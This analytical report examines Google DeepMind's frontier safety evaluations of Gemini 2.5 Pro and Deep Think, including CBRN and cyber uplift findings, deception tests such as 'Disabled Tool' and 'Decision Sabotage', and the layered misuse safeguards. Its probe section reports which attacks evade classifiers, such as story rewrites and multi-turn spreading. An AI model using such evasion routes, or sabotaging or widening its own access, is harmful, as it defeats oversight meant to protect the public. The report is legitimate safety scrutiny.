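Google had built a new benchmark to test for this level, based on four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. It sorted the challenges by difficulty, with the hard ones at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. The March model solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. Google doesn't state which result triggered the alert. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* infers that it was the 4 hard challenges the model solved, and expects that the model would already do much better with better supporting software and tools.

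After the cyber alert, Google thought it possible that revisions in the next few months would produce a model that reached the CCL. It therefore repeated some of its cyber tests on the May version, which solved 5 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard challenges, and found that this version had not reached the CCL either. For CBRN, Google relied on the March results to assess the May version.

In the technical report, the number of hard challenges solved rose to 6 out of 12, and Google called the model's aptitude for them "surprisingly high". Google still concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, but softened its reasoning. In May it wrote that the model still struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, and in June with "many" of them. Google counts a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds. It allowed 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge for the June results but didn't give the number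 in May, so the higher score could reflect a better model, more attempts or both. Outsiders also can't tell how many hard challenges a model would have to solve for Google to decide that it had reached the CCL.

### What changed by the end of June

Google copied the CBRN section of the card into the technical report almost word for word. It corrected the spelling of WMDP and removed "more" in two places. It now described some answers as "technically precise" instead of "more technically precise" than those of earlier models, which is a slightly stronger claim about what the model could do. Google also extended its conclusion on all the CCLs to every version up to 17 June, but did not specify in the CBRN section which version its experts had tested. It updated the card again on 27 June, and this edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), refers readers to the technical report for more detail.

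Some of the published figures for the March model changed between documents, although the model was the same:

| Result for the March model | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text policy violations, change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.6% (16 April) | −7.0% (9 May) |
| Image-to-text policy violations, change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.2% (16 April) | −0.8% (9 May) |
| Instruction following, change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | +12.6% (16 April) | +4.3% (9 May) |
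| Success rate on the "Disabled Tool" challenge | 46% (9 May) | 42% (17 June) |
| Success rate on the "Decision Sabotage" challenge | About 45% (9 May) | About 44% (17 June) |

The top three rows are the general safety scores that Google had published in its card of 16 April. In the revised card, Google warned that it had calculated the scores with improved tests and that they were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Improved tests are a good reason for scores to change, but the reported gain in instruction following shrank by about two-thirds in 23 days, which suggests that the exact size of any of these changes deserves little weight.

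The bottom two rows come from tests for deceptive alignment, and the differences are small. On "Disabled Tool", where the model has to give itself access to more tools, the difference is two trials out of 50. Google gave no reason for it. Google also corrected the number of challenges in its new cyber benchmark. It gave the number as 50 in the model card, although the scores it published added up to 48, and changed it to 48 in the technical report.

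### The outside testers' findings

The main new CBRN evidence in the technical report is a summary of what outside groups found. These groups, still unnamed, included civil society organisations and companies. Google paid them and asked them to develop their own methods independently of its internal tests. They worked for "a number of weeks", mainly on the 6 May version, and did not test the final, generally available version. Their work gave Google CBRN evidence about the 6 May version, for which its own table had "N/A".

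One group assessed chemical and biological risks. Its specialists, in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics, played malicious actors with a defined mission in a realistic scenario. They questioned the model for the most useful information they could get, then wrote a plan that had to be feasible with the scenario's limited time and resources. The group graded each plan on whether the science and the logistics would work. This exercise addresses the CCL more directly than a multiple-choice test does, because it examines whether separate pieces of advice can be combined into a workable plan.

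The researchers found that the model gave detailed information in some scenarios and was often accurate about experiments and problem solving, but that its steps were too broad and high-level to enable a malicious actor. This finding is moderately reassuring, particularly because specialists should be better than low-resourced actors at asking the right questions and spotting useful answers. It is also the only open-ended evidence on chemistry that Google published for the model. Google did not publish how many scenarios there were or what grades the plans received.

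Another group examined radiological and nuclear risks. It asked single questions across the whole chain of steps towards harm, then used longer conversations to probe the high-risk topics. It found the answers accurate but not technically detailed enough to act on. Google notes that this group did not measure uplift, so its findings don't directly show whether the model would substantially increase an actor's abilities.

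Both findings are milder than Google's own, since its internal experts had called some answers potentially actionable. The groups may have asked different questions or applied a stricter standard. Their access to the model may also explain the difference. Google let them prompt it through AI Studio and turn off the safety filters there, as ordinary developers could, but does not mention giving them a version without refusal training. If that training made the model vaguer on dangerous topics, the groups' tests would have understated its knowledge.

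The groups gave Google their analyses along with the raw prompts and answers. Google DeepMind's own specialists then rated how severe the outputs were and noted whether any crossed a CCL. Google did not publish those ratings.

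## August 2025: the early-warning finding for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025 and published its model card, including the framework results, the same day. Deep Think pursues several lines of thought in parallel before it answers, and Google used new reinforcement learning methods to improve its multi-step reasoning. Subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan could use it in the Gemini app for a set number of requests a day, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google gave a much slower version, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, only to selected mathematicians and researchers.

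Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is 20 pages long, and more than half of it covers the framework results. In it, Google reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, which no earlier Gemini model had done. Google did not know whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself.

### Why Google ran the full tests

Under version 2.0 of the FSF, Google DeepMind intends to test any of its strongest models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities, and this is why it tested Deep Think. The company refers to "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had tested before, but it doesn't describe the differences or explain how large they have to be to count. Its ordinary benchmark scores give some idea:

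| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 74.2% | 87.6% |

None of these is a CBRN test, but a 13-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is large. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, the model's score on the same exam fell by one point.

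Without the rule about exceptional increases, Google could have treated Deep Think as another revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro, inferred its CBRN result from the March tests, as it did for the May version, and missed the alert.

### What Google claimed and what it left open

Google DeepMind found that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, and that it needed further study before making a final assessment.

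An alert on its own means only that the model may reach the CCL soon, and Google can issue one even when it is confident the model is still below the CCL. It did so in the same card for Cyber Uplift Level 1, where Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but Google's verdict was an unqualified "CCL not reached".

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence does not exclude the possibility that the model has reached the CCL. Google gives no probability, and the phrase is compatible with a 5% chance or a 90% chance. If Google had found that the model had reached the CCL, the framework would have required the full safety-case process. Google did not make that finding, but it prepared safeguards and an internal safety case as a precaution.

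These claims are easy to confuse, and The Decoder confused them in its launch report. It wrote that Deep Think had crossed "a critical threshold" in some areas, which sounds like the CCL. It then wrote that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold for CBRN, a weaker claim than Google's, and explained reaching that threshold as significant help for low-resourced actors, which comes from the definition of the CCL.

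Google's own wording made such mistakes more likely, because it changed from one part of the card to another:

| Part of the card | Google's wording on CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|
| Main findings | "considered at early alert threshold" |
| Table of results | "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" |
| CBRN section | "considered at early warning" |
| Mitigations section | "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the CCL |
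| Closing summary | "has reached the early warning alert threshold" |

The difference between "considered at" and "has reached" is probably loose drafting, but the difference between "more evaluation needed" and "cannot rule out" is more important. A company might need more evaluation because it has done very little, whereas a company that cannot rule something out after a full set of tests has found evidence that points towards it. Google used the more worrying phrase only on page 19, so someone who looked up the verdict in the results table would have missed it.

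Google's description of the uplift varies too. In the table of results, the model "provides uplift in some stages of some harm journeys". Google mentions areas of "significant" uplift in the main findings and calls the uplift "substantial" in the results of its expert red-teaming. Both adjectives echo the definition of the CCL, but Google applies them to parts of an attack, while the CCL concerns the attacker's overall ability. Google left open whether help with the parts adds up to a substantial increase in that overall ability.

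Google does not name the scenarios or stages in which the model was strong. It withholds the details of its threat models to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but it also does not say whether the alert was about biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons, or more than one of these.

### Better scores and the same bottlenecks

Google DeepMind began with the two methods it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On every multiple-choice benchmark, Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model. On the open-ended questions, which used the same prompts as before, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think's answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. In some domains, it found answers that were more technically precise, potentially actionable and, in a new description, "practically realistic". It still had no open-ended internal test for chemistry.

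Google then reports that Deep Think "did not consistently or completely enable progress through all key bottleneck steps". It had written almost the same sentence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its main argument that the model had not reached the CCL. The same argument would have cleared Deep Think, but Google evidently no longer considered it sufficient. This is probably because Google had run an additional test, which it describes as a primary driver of the finding, together with the model's general capabilities.

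### The expert survey

For this test, Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external experts red-team the model on specific scenarios. The experts assessed every part of the path to harm, based on what a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. Google chose the scenarios using early signals from its regular tests and the model's current performance. It then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save.

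The experts estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the path. They disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model. Google published none of their estimates, so readers don't know the range of the baselines, the size of the increase or the amount of time saved. It also didn't say how many scenarios there were or whether its own staff and the outside experts gave similar answers.

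The missing baseline is especially important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the experts thought the model tripled an attacker's chance of success:

| Chance without the model (invented) | Chance with the model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2 |
| 5% | 15% | 100 |

The relative increase is the same in every row, but the bottom row has 5,000 times as many extra successes as the top one. Two experts could agree on the tripling but disagree about the baseline, and so be describing very different dangers. Even when a low baseline makes the added chance tiny, it matters if the attack could kill a very large number of people. But nobody can work out how much it matters from the relative increase alone, and the framework does not specify whether a "substantial increase in ability" is relative or absolute.

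Uplift in only some parts of an attack creates a similar difficulty. In an invented attack with four independent steps, suppose an unaided attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of three steps and a 1% chance of completing the hardest one. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.125%. If a model raises the chance for each of the three easier steps to 90% but doesn't help with the hardest, the overall chance rises to about 0.73%. That is nearly six times higher, but the attacker still fails more than 99 times in 100. Experts could fairly describe this result as substantial uplift in some parts of the attack or as an attack that is still out of reach.

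Google's reason for keeping its threat models secret applies to the scenarios but hardly to the survey results, because a median estimate for an unnamed scenario would be of very little use to an attacker. Google may have worried that a figure based on 15 people's guesses about rare events would look more precise than it was. That is a fair concern, but Google could have addressed it by publishing the range.

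Even so, the survey was an improvement on what Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the experts estimated an attacker's chance of success, which is much closer to the definition of the CCL than a virology test score is. Expert judgement was decisive for Deep Think, but most of Google DeepMind's biorisk evaluations are benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of companies' model cards, puts the share at around 80%, compared with around 50% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic. It warns that benchmarks saturate quickly and that their implications for biorisk are uncertain.

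Nobody has a record of real attacks with and without AI to check the experts' judgement against. Google also picked scenarios where it already had reason for concern, so the results may overstate the uplift across all scenarios. This bias is sensible for an early warning, which is meant to find the worst cases.

### Outside testers and real-world obstacles

Google also gave the model to independent specialist groups, which it again did not name, and had only interim CBRN results from them when it published the card. It likens this work to an external audit, which is generous because the public has neither the groups' names nor their reports.

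According to Google DeepMind, these groups found that Deep Think was good at distilling complex questions and showed better planning, with "specific and sometimes actionable technical capability". Its answers varied, and occasionally contained inconsistencies or errors that only someone with expert knowledge would notice. Google concluded that the model was somewhat more capable than earlier models but had some of the same limitations, and planned more testing.

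This is a clear change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers outside testers had found too broad or not detailed enough to act on. With Deep Think, the remaining obstacle seems to be unreliable answers more than vague ones. Errors that only an expert can spot are a serious problem for a low-resourced attacker, who is unlikely to have access to an expert, so this part of the interim results is some evidence against the model having reached the CCL. That evidence would be weaker if the errors varied between answers, because a user could then find some of them by asking again.

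Google notes that producing such a threat in the real world is prone to failure and requires restricted tools and materials as well as specialised knowledge and skills. The need for restricted materials is reassuring because a chatbot can't supply them, but a capable model might provide the specialised knowledge. These obstacles don't settle whether Deep Think reached the CCL, which concerns how much a model improves an attacker's chances. An attack can become much more feasible while remaining difficult.

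Google tested a preliminary implementation of Deep Think with a slightly different thinking prompt from the released model's. It later changed the serving configuration so that the model could handle longer outputs. Google does not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment. This is plausible, although better handling of long outputs could make the released model somewhat more useful for planning multi-step tasks.

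Google ran the capability tests without the additional safeguards it added for the launch. This was the right choice for assessing a CCL, but it means the finding does not show how much dangerous help an ordinary subscriber could get. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google does not specify whether the test version had been through refusal training.

### The answer in November

Version 2.0 of the framework sets no deadline for a final assessment, and Google did not publish one in August. It gave its conclusion in November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is about a different model. Google wrote there that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL. It then stated that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met", but did not withdraw the alert.

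Google settled the question for itself, but it doesn't describe its analysis, which makes the answer very hard to assess. It doesn't say when it did the work, whether it ran new tests or reinterpreted old ones, or whether the same 15 experts took part. It also doesn't report what the outside groups found after their interim results.

Google had meanwhile changed the definition of the level. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September, between the August finding and the November answer, and said that it had incorporated lessons from implementing earlier versions. The two definitions differ in both the attacker and the outcome:

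| | Definition in August 2025 | Definition in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Low-resourced | Low to medium resourced |
| What the model gives | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| Result | Substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

The new definition covers more attackers, which makes the level easier to reach. But it also requires additional expected harm, roughly the added chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, which could make the level harder to reach. In the top row of the invented survey results, a model triples an attacker's chances but adds only 0.002 percentage points. Someone could argue that this is a substantial increase in ability under the August definition, but whether it meets the November definition would depend on how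 many people the attack might kill and how many attackers might try.

Google does not say which definition it used for Deep Think. In the November report, its verdict on Deep Think comes just before its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, which it introduces with "Under the updated FSF". This suggests that Google judged Deep Think by the old definition, but it is fairly weak evidence for such an important point.

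Google DeepMind found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on LAB-Bench than Deep Think, the best earlier model on that benchmark, and about the same on a virology test. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google attributes this to an updated framework that is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". New red-teaming also showed minimal uplift, so the new definition may not be the whole explanation. But under that definition, a model that reached the alert threshold in August might not have reached it in November.

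Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for deployment with respect to severe risks if it has reached no CCL. The one-sentence verdict in the November report therefore removed the framework's main reason for requiring special CBRN safeguards on Deep Think. Google said in the same report that it would continue to deploy CBRN mitigations as a precaution.

Google's later public statements are consistent with the November answer but add no evidence for it. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company would not launch a model that was reaching a CCL without appropriate mitigations, as reported in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said the threshold had not yet been reached and cited the tests Google runs throughout development.

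### Did the safety buffer work?

When Google DeepMind announced the framework in 2024, it promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL. The tests that gave this warning for Deep Think also left open the possibility that the model had already reached one. In June, Google had concluded that no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 17 June had reached a CCL. About six weeks later, it could not rule this out for Deep Think, a model in the same family.

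If capability were a single number, with the alert threshold at *A* and the CCL at *L*, the buffer would be *L* − *A*. Google estimated that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was below *A*. It could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, so its estimate for Deep Think plus a margin of uncertainty *e* was at least *L*. The increase between the two estimates, plus *e*, was therefore larger than the buffer.

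The increase in capability need not have exceeded the buffer by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *A* is 80 and *L* is 100, and that Google estimated the March model at 75 and Deep Think at 88, with an uncertainty of 15 points. The estimate rose by 13 points, well within the 20-point buffer, but Deep Think's true level could be as high as 103, so Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. If Google's November answer is correct, something like this probably happened, and Deep Think was between *A* and *L*, where the buffer is meant to catch a model.

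In that case the buffer was wide enough to cover the model's progress, but not Google's uncertainty about that progress. Google seems to have recognised that this uncertainty was important. In November, Google DeepMind described a separate "safety margin" to allow for the limits of its threat models and tests, and a formal category for models that it "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

The tests of the March model may also have been too lenient. Google reports adding in-depth expert red-teaming for Deep Think, so its estimates for the two models came from different methods. If the 15 experts had worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they might have found substantial uplift there too, and the alert would then have come months earlier. Google reports no such comparison, which would have been a fairly direct way to find out how much of the change came from the model and how much from the test.

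Version 1.0 of the framework included a target for the size of the buffer. Google DeepMind planned tests that it was confident would set off the alert before a model came within a sixfold increase in "effective compute", or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. Effective compute combines model size, training data, algorithmic progress and computing power. Google left these figures out of version 2.0.

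The old target would have been hard to apply to Deep Think anyway. Much of the model's advantage comes from the extra computation it uses on each answer, and Google's 2024 definition of effective compute does not make clear whether this counts. If it doesn't, a company could use up much of its buffer by giving an existing model more computation per answer, without raising its measured effective compute. The rule about exceptional increases is the better protection here, and it led Google to run the tests on Deep Think before public release. But Google lost the time to finish its assessment before launch, so it released Deep Think with the question unresolved and relied on its safeguards instead.

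## What the Deep Think card disclosed about its safeguards

The Deep Think model card has about a page at the end, and a short table in the CBRN section, on the safeguards Google DeepMind relied on for the release. It lists five: threat modelling, interventions in the model and the system around it, usage monitoring, account enforcement, and red-teaming of the safeguards themselves. Google explains what each one is for but publishes no figures on how well any of them works.

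### The five safeguards

Google uses threat modelling to identify what its other safeguards need to block. Google's specialists and outside partners worked out how a low-resourced actor might cause a mass casualty event, then looked for the "bottlenecking steps", the steps that are both highly complex and crucial to success. This focus makes sense because much of the relevant science is ordinarily taught at university, and a model that refused to discuss any of it would be of little use to biologists and chemists.

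However, the other safeguards depend on the experts choosing the right steps. If the experts overlooked a route to an attack, Google may be letting through the requests that matter most. Help with easier steps can also matter, as in the invented four-step attack described earlier, and a safeguard that covered only the hardest step would not prevent that help. Google says its experts are still revising the threat models. It doesn't say how many routes the models cover, who the outside partners are, or whether anyone independent has checked the list of bottlenecks.

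The interventions are the only safeguard that acts before the user gets an answer. Google says they "prevent" Deep Think from helping where it believes the help would materially assist a CBRN attack, and that they have little effect on harmless answers. Later in the same passage, it claims only that the interventions and its rate limits together make it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information. This weaker claim is more believable because no developer has shown that its safeguards stop every attempt.

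Google doesn't say what the interventions are, but it says it followed the principles of Shah and colleagues, who describe several options. A developer can train the model to refuse, or try to suppress the dangerous knowledge. It can also run separate classifiers on the user's prompt or the model's answer, and respond to flagged text by ending the conversation, inserting an instruction to refuse, or handing the question to a weaker model. These options differ a lot in strength. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, and they accept that models may never be fully resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). It would help to know whether Deep Think has a separate CBRN classifier or relies mostly on refusals. The term "system-level" suggests something beyond refusal training.

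The rate limits slow trial and error, since a user with a set number of requests a day can't try thousands of variations of a prompt. Google doesn't give the limit in the card. An attacker could get around it by opening several accounts, although each would need a paid subscription.

In Google's general safety tests, Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe. Google counts unnecessary refusals against the model on this test, so the result is somewhat relevant to how the safeguards affect harmless users. But it doesn't show how often Deep Think will refuse a biologist's legitimate questions, because the test isn't specific to CBRN and Google doesn't say whether the CBRN interventions were switched on during it.

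Usage monitoring has two tiers. An automated system reviews how people use the model and flags possible misuse, and then human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, read the flagged prompts and answers. All of this happens offline, after the model has answered, so a user may already have a dangerous answer by the time anyone reads it. Google points out that an offline system can be slower and more powerful than a filter that runs while the user waits. Google also uses the monitoring to check how well the other safeguards work and to discover new kinds of misuse.

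Google doesn't say how much of the model's use the automated system covers, or how long a flagged conversation waits for a human reviewer. It also doesn't say whether the system looks at single prompts, whole conversations or a user's entire history. Shah and colleagues list all of these as possible inputs, along with other users' conversations. The choice matters because someone who asks for one small piece of information at a time may look harmless in every conversation. Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem in banking, where customers split large transactions across several days or banks to avoid a rule that banks report anything over $10,000.

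As a last step after human review, "egregious" cases of confirmed misuse are "subject to potential account enforcement", which can include disabling the account. This wording doesn't commit Google to act, and the card gives no criteria for enforcement and no number of accounts Google has acted against. It also doesn't mention stopping banned users from opening new accounts or reporting anyone to the authorities. Disabling an account may prevent further help, but the user keeps whatever they have already learned.

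Google also has CBRN specialists try to get dangerous answers out of Gemini, and red teams continually test how well the safeguards resist universal and query-specific jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of questions, while a query-specific one has to be adapted to each question. Google doesn't publish the results, which it says it uses to improve the safeguards. Readers don't know how many people took part, how many hours they spent, whether they found a universal jailbreak, or whether Google gave the red teams the extra advantages that Shah and colleagues recommend.

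### Repeated chances to catch an attacker

Google's approach doesn't require any single safeguard to be perfect. Google argues that creating a CBRN weapon is a long and complex process, so an attacker would need many interactions with the model to make substantial progress. The safeguards could stop the attacker at any of these interactions. Google also says the interventions make its misuse detection more effective. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a blocked user has to keep trying, and repeated attempts are easier to notice.

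The strength of this argument depends on whether the chances are independent of one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 20 harmful exchanges and that the safeguards catch an average of 10% of such exchanges:

| How detection works (invented) | Chance that the attacker is never caught |
|---|---|
| Every exchange has a separate 10% chance of detection | 0.9²⁰, or about 12% |
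| Half of attackers have a disguise that always works; the rest face a separate 20% chance each time | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 51% |
| The safeguards catch 10% of attackers every time and the rest never | 90% |

The average detection rate is the same in every row, but the attacker's chance of escaping ranges from 12% to 90%. Repeated chances to catch an attacker make a weak safeguard fairly strong if detections are independent, but add almost nothing if they are strongly correlated, because whatever fooled the safeguard once will fool it again. A universal jailbreak would produce this kind of correlation, so it matters a great deal whether Google's red teams found one.

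Correlation between layers causes the same problem. If a real-time filter and an offline monitor each miss 20% of attacks, together they miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same attacks. Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods because they have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but they also say research on combining two such techniques had not quantified the benefit. Google can reasonably expect its layers to differ, since a human specialist may recognize a trick that fools an automated filter. But the specialists only see what the automated tier flags, so they can't catch the attacks it misses.

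Detection also has to come early enough. Even in the top row of the table, the attacker has about a 35% chance of completing the first ten exchanges without being caught. Deep Think can produce up to 192,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in one answer, so an attacker may need fewer exchanges than with a model that writes short replies. Google doesn't say how many exchanges it expects an attack to take.

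### The internal safety case

Google combined the safeguards and the red-teaming results into a safety case, and concluded from it that the safeguards "address the risks we have identified". Its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviewed the case before launch. Google hasn't published the case or a summary of its argument.

Google couldn't make an inability case because the model might have reached the CCL, so it had to argue that the safeguards would hold. The card omits the evidence for that argument. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) also calls for a safety case to consider the likelihood and consequences of misuse. Google must therefore have judged how much risk remained after the safeguards, but readers don't know what it concluded or how much risk it was willing to accept.

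Shah and colleagues adopt the UK Ministry of Defence definition, under which a safety case holds only for a given use in a given environment. An argument for Deep Think's safety that relies on daily limits in the Gemini app might therefore not hold for a developer service where software can send requests all day. Google doesn't say whether its safety case covers any product besides the app, or whether the safeguards apply to the slower, gold-medal version of the model. The second omission is less worrying because only a small group chosen by Google has that version, and that group is a much smaller risk than the general public.

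As far as the card shows, the review was entirely internal. The RSC also made the release decision. Google says the council "reviewed" the case but doesn't say the council found it adequate, which is the framework's test for a model at a CCL. The council presumably did, since it approved the release. An internal council can be rigorous, and its members can see secret details that Google could never publish, but they work for a company that benefits from the release. Google doesn't report who they are, what objections they raised or whether they asked for changes.

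In September 2025, Google DeepMind described its safety-case reviews as "detailed analyses demonstrating how risks have been reduced to manageable levels". The analysis for Deep Think may well fit that description, but Google has not demonstrated this to anyone outside the company.

### Protection against theft

None of these safeguards would restrain someone who stole the model's weights, so Google also says that its security measures "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", the security level that its framework sets for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

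This claim is weaker than it may sound, because Google DeepMind explains in the framework that it is referring to RAND's security principles, not to the concrete measures that RAND also describes. An outsider therefore can't check the claim against RAND's list of measures. Google DeepMind defends this choice by saying that AI security is an active area of research and that the right measures will change substantially. This is a fair reason not to commit to a fixed list for years, but it wouldn't have prevented Google from saying in August 2025, at least in general terms, which measures it had in place.

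The claim is still plausible, because Level 2 is the lowest level the framework recommends for any misuse threshold. Google also has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, and says its overall security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. The word "already" suggests that the CBRN alert didn't lead to new security measures. In the card, Google mentions no outside audit of the claim.

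### The 2026 research on probes

Google researchers have since published much more detail about one type of safeguard, the activation probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies these probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little to the cost of the service. Having a second, comparably capable language model read every prompt could double that cost.

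The researchers tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main problem was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks placed among large amounts of computer code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The researchers' preferred probe scores small windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score, and it missed only 3% of these attacks. They compared it with ordinary language models that they had instructed to spot harmful prompts. The results for the preferred probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash in that role include:

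| Test | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks, wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns of a conversation, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
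| Attacks rewritten as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Even with a low false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, most of the probe's flags would be wrong if attacks were rare. If a million prompts included 100 short attacks, the preferred probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. A second stage of review is therefore very useful. Kramár and colleagues tested a system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The improvement suggests that the two methods don't always fail on the same prompts.

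Both methods did much worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks by rewriting them as stories. If the methods' errors were independent, both would miss about 0.7% of the short attacks but almost 9% of the rewritten ones. The true figures could be higher, because a story that fools one method may be more likely to fool the other. The researchers don't report how often both methods missed the same attack. They do say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

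Attacks that emerged over several turns were also harder to catch than short ones. This is relevant to Google's argument about repeated interactions, because extra turns can give the safeguards more chances to detect the purpose of a request, but can also give an attacker room to hide it. The result is only weak evidence about Deep Think, because the probes were trained on just 41 examples of this kind of attack, and a weapons project would probably stretch over many separate conversations.

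None of these misuse tests covers CBRN. Kramár and colleagues name CBRN attacks as a danger that such safeguards should prevent, and they cite the Deep Think card as evidence that the risk is real. But they chose to test cyber misuse, partly because harmful requests in that field closely resemble legitimate ones. They expect many of their findings to carry over to other fields. This seems reasonable for the design of the probes, but less so for the error rates, which depend on the prompts.

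The paper also reports that its findings informed how Google deployed cyber-misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. It doesn't say which products have the probes or how often the deployed probes make mistakes. Its figures therefore describe research versions of a safeguard and can't replace those missing for Deep Think.

### Secrecy and overall figures

Google's reason for keeping its threat models secret, preventing misuse, is a good one. A list of the hardest steps in a biological attack, with notes on where the model helps, would be useful to an attacker. But Google gives no reason for withholding figures on how well the safeguards work. Those figures vary in how sensitive they are:

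| Missing figure | Why it matters | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests blocked | Shows how well the interventions work | Low as an overall average, higher if split by weapon or attack step |
| False-alarm rate | Shows the cost to legitimate users | Very low |
| Red-team hours and results | Shows how hard people tried to break the safeguards | Low if Google leaves out the methods |
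| Share of use that Google monitors | Shows whether some misuse goes unseen | Moderate if there are large gaps |
| Delay before human review | Shows how much an attacker could learn first | Moderate |
| Products covered | Shows whether attackers could simply go elsewhere | Low if Google covers them all |

Google can't easily argue that overall error rates are too dangerous to publish, because its own researchers have published them. The probe paper reports that the preferred probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, and Google published this figure after deciding to use probes in its products. Biological weapons could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, so Google may reasonably be more careful with CBRN, but that is a better reason to leave out the test prompts and methods than to leave out every percentage.

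A more serious objection is that a single percentage can mislead. A company could report that it blocked 99% of dangerous requests after testing mostly obvious ones, or raise its block rate by refusing more harmless questions. Kramár and colleagues made this trade-off explicit when they set the sensitivity of their probes, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Neither the block rate nor the false-alarm rate would mean much unless Google published both, with a general description of the tests.

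Google should have at least some of these figures. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its periodic reviews of safeguards should draw on misuse incidents, continued testing and "statistics about our intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes". Some of these statistics may not have existed on 1 August, since Google couldn't measure misuse of a product it had just launched. But before launch, the RSC had reviewed a safety case based on red-teaming results, so Google had those results when it published the card. It could have added the monitoring figures later, because it says in the card that it may update its model cards from time to time.

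## How Anthropic and OpenAI documented the same step in 2025

Deep Think was the third model in about ten weeks that an AI company launched with extra safeguards because the model might help someone make a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. None of the three companies claimed to have proved its model dangerous. Because they were in nearly the same position, the earlier launches give a good idea of what Google could have published about Deep Think.

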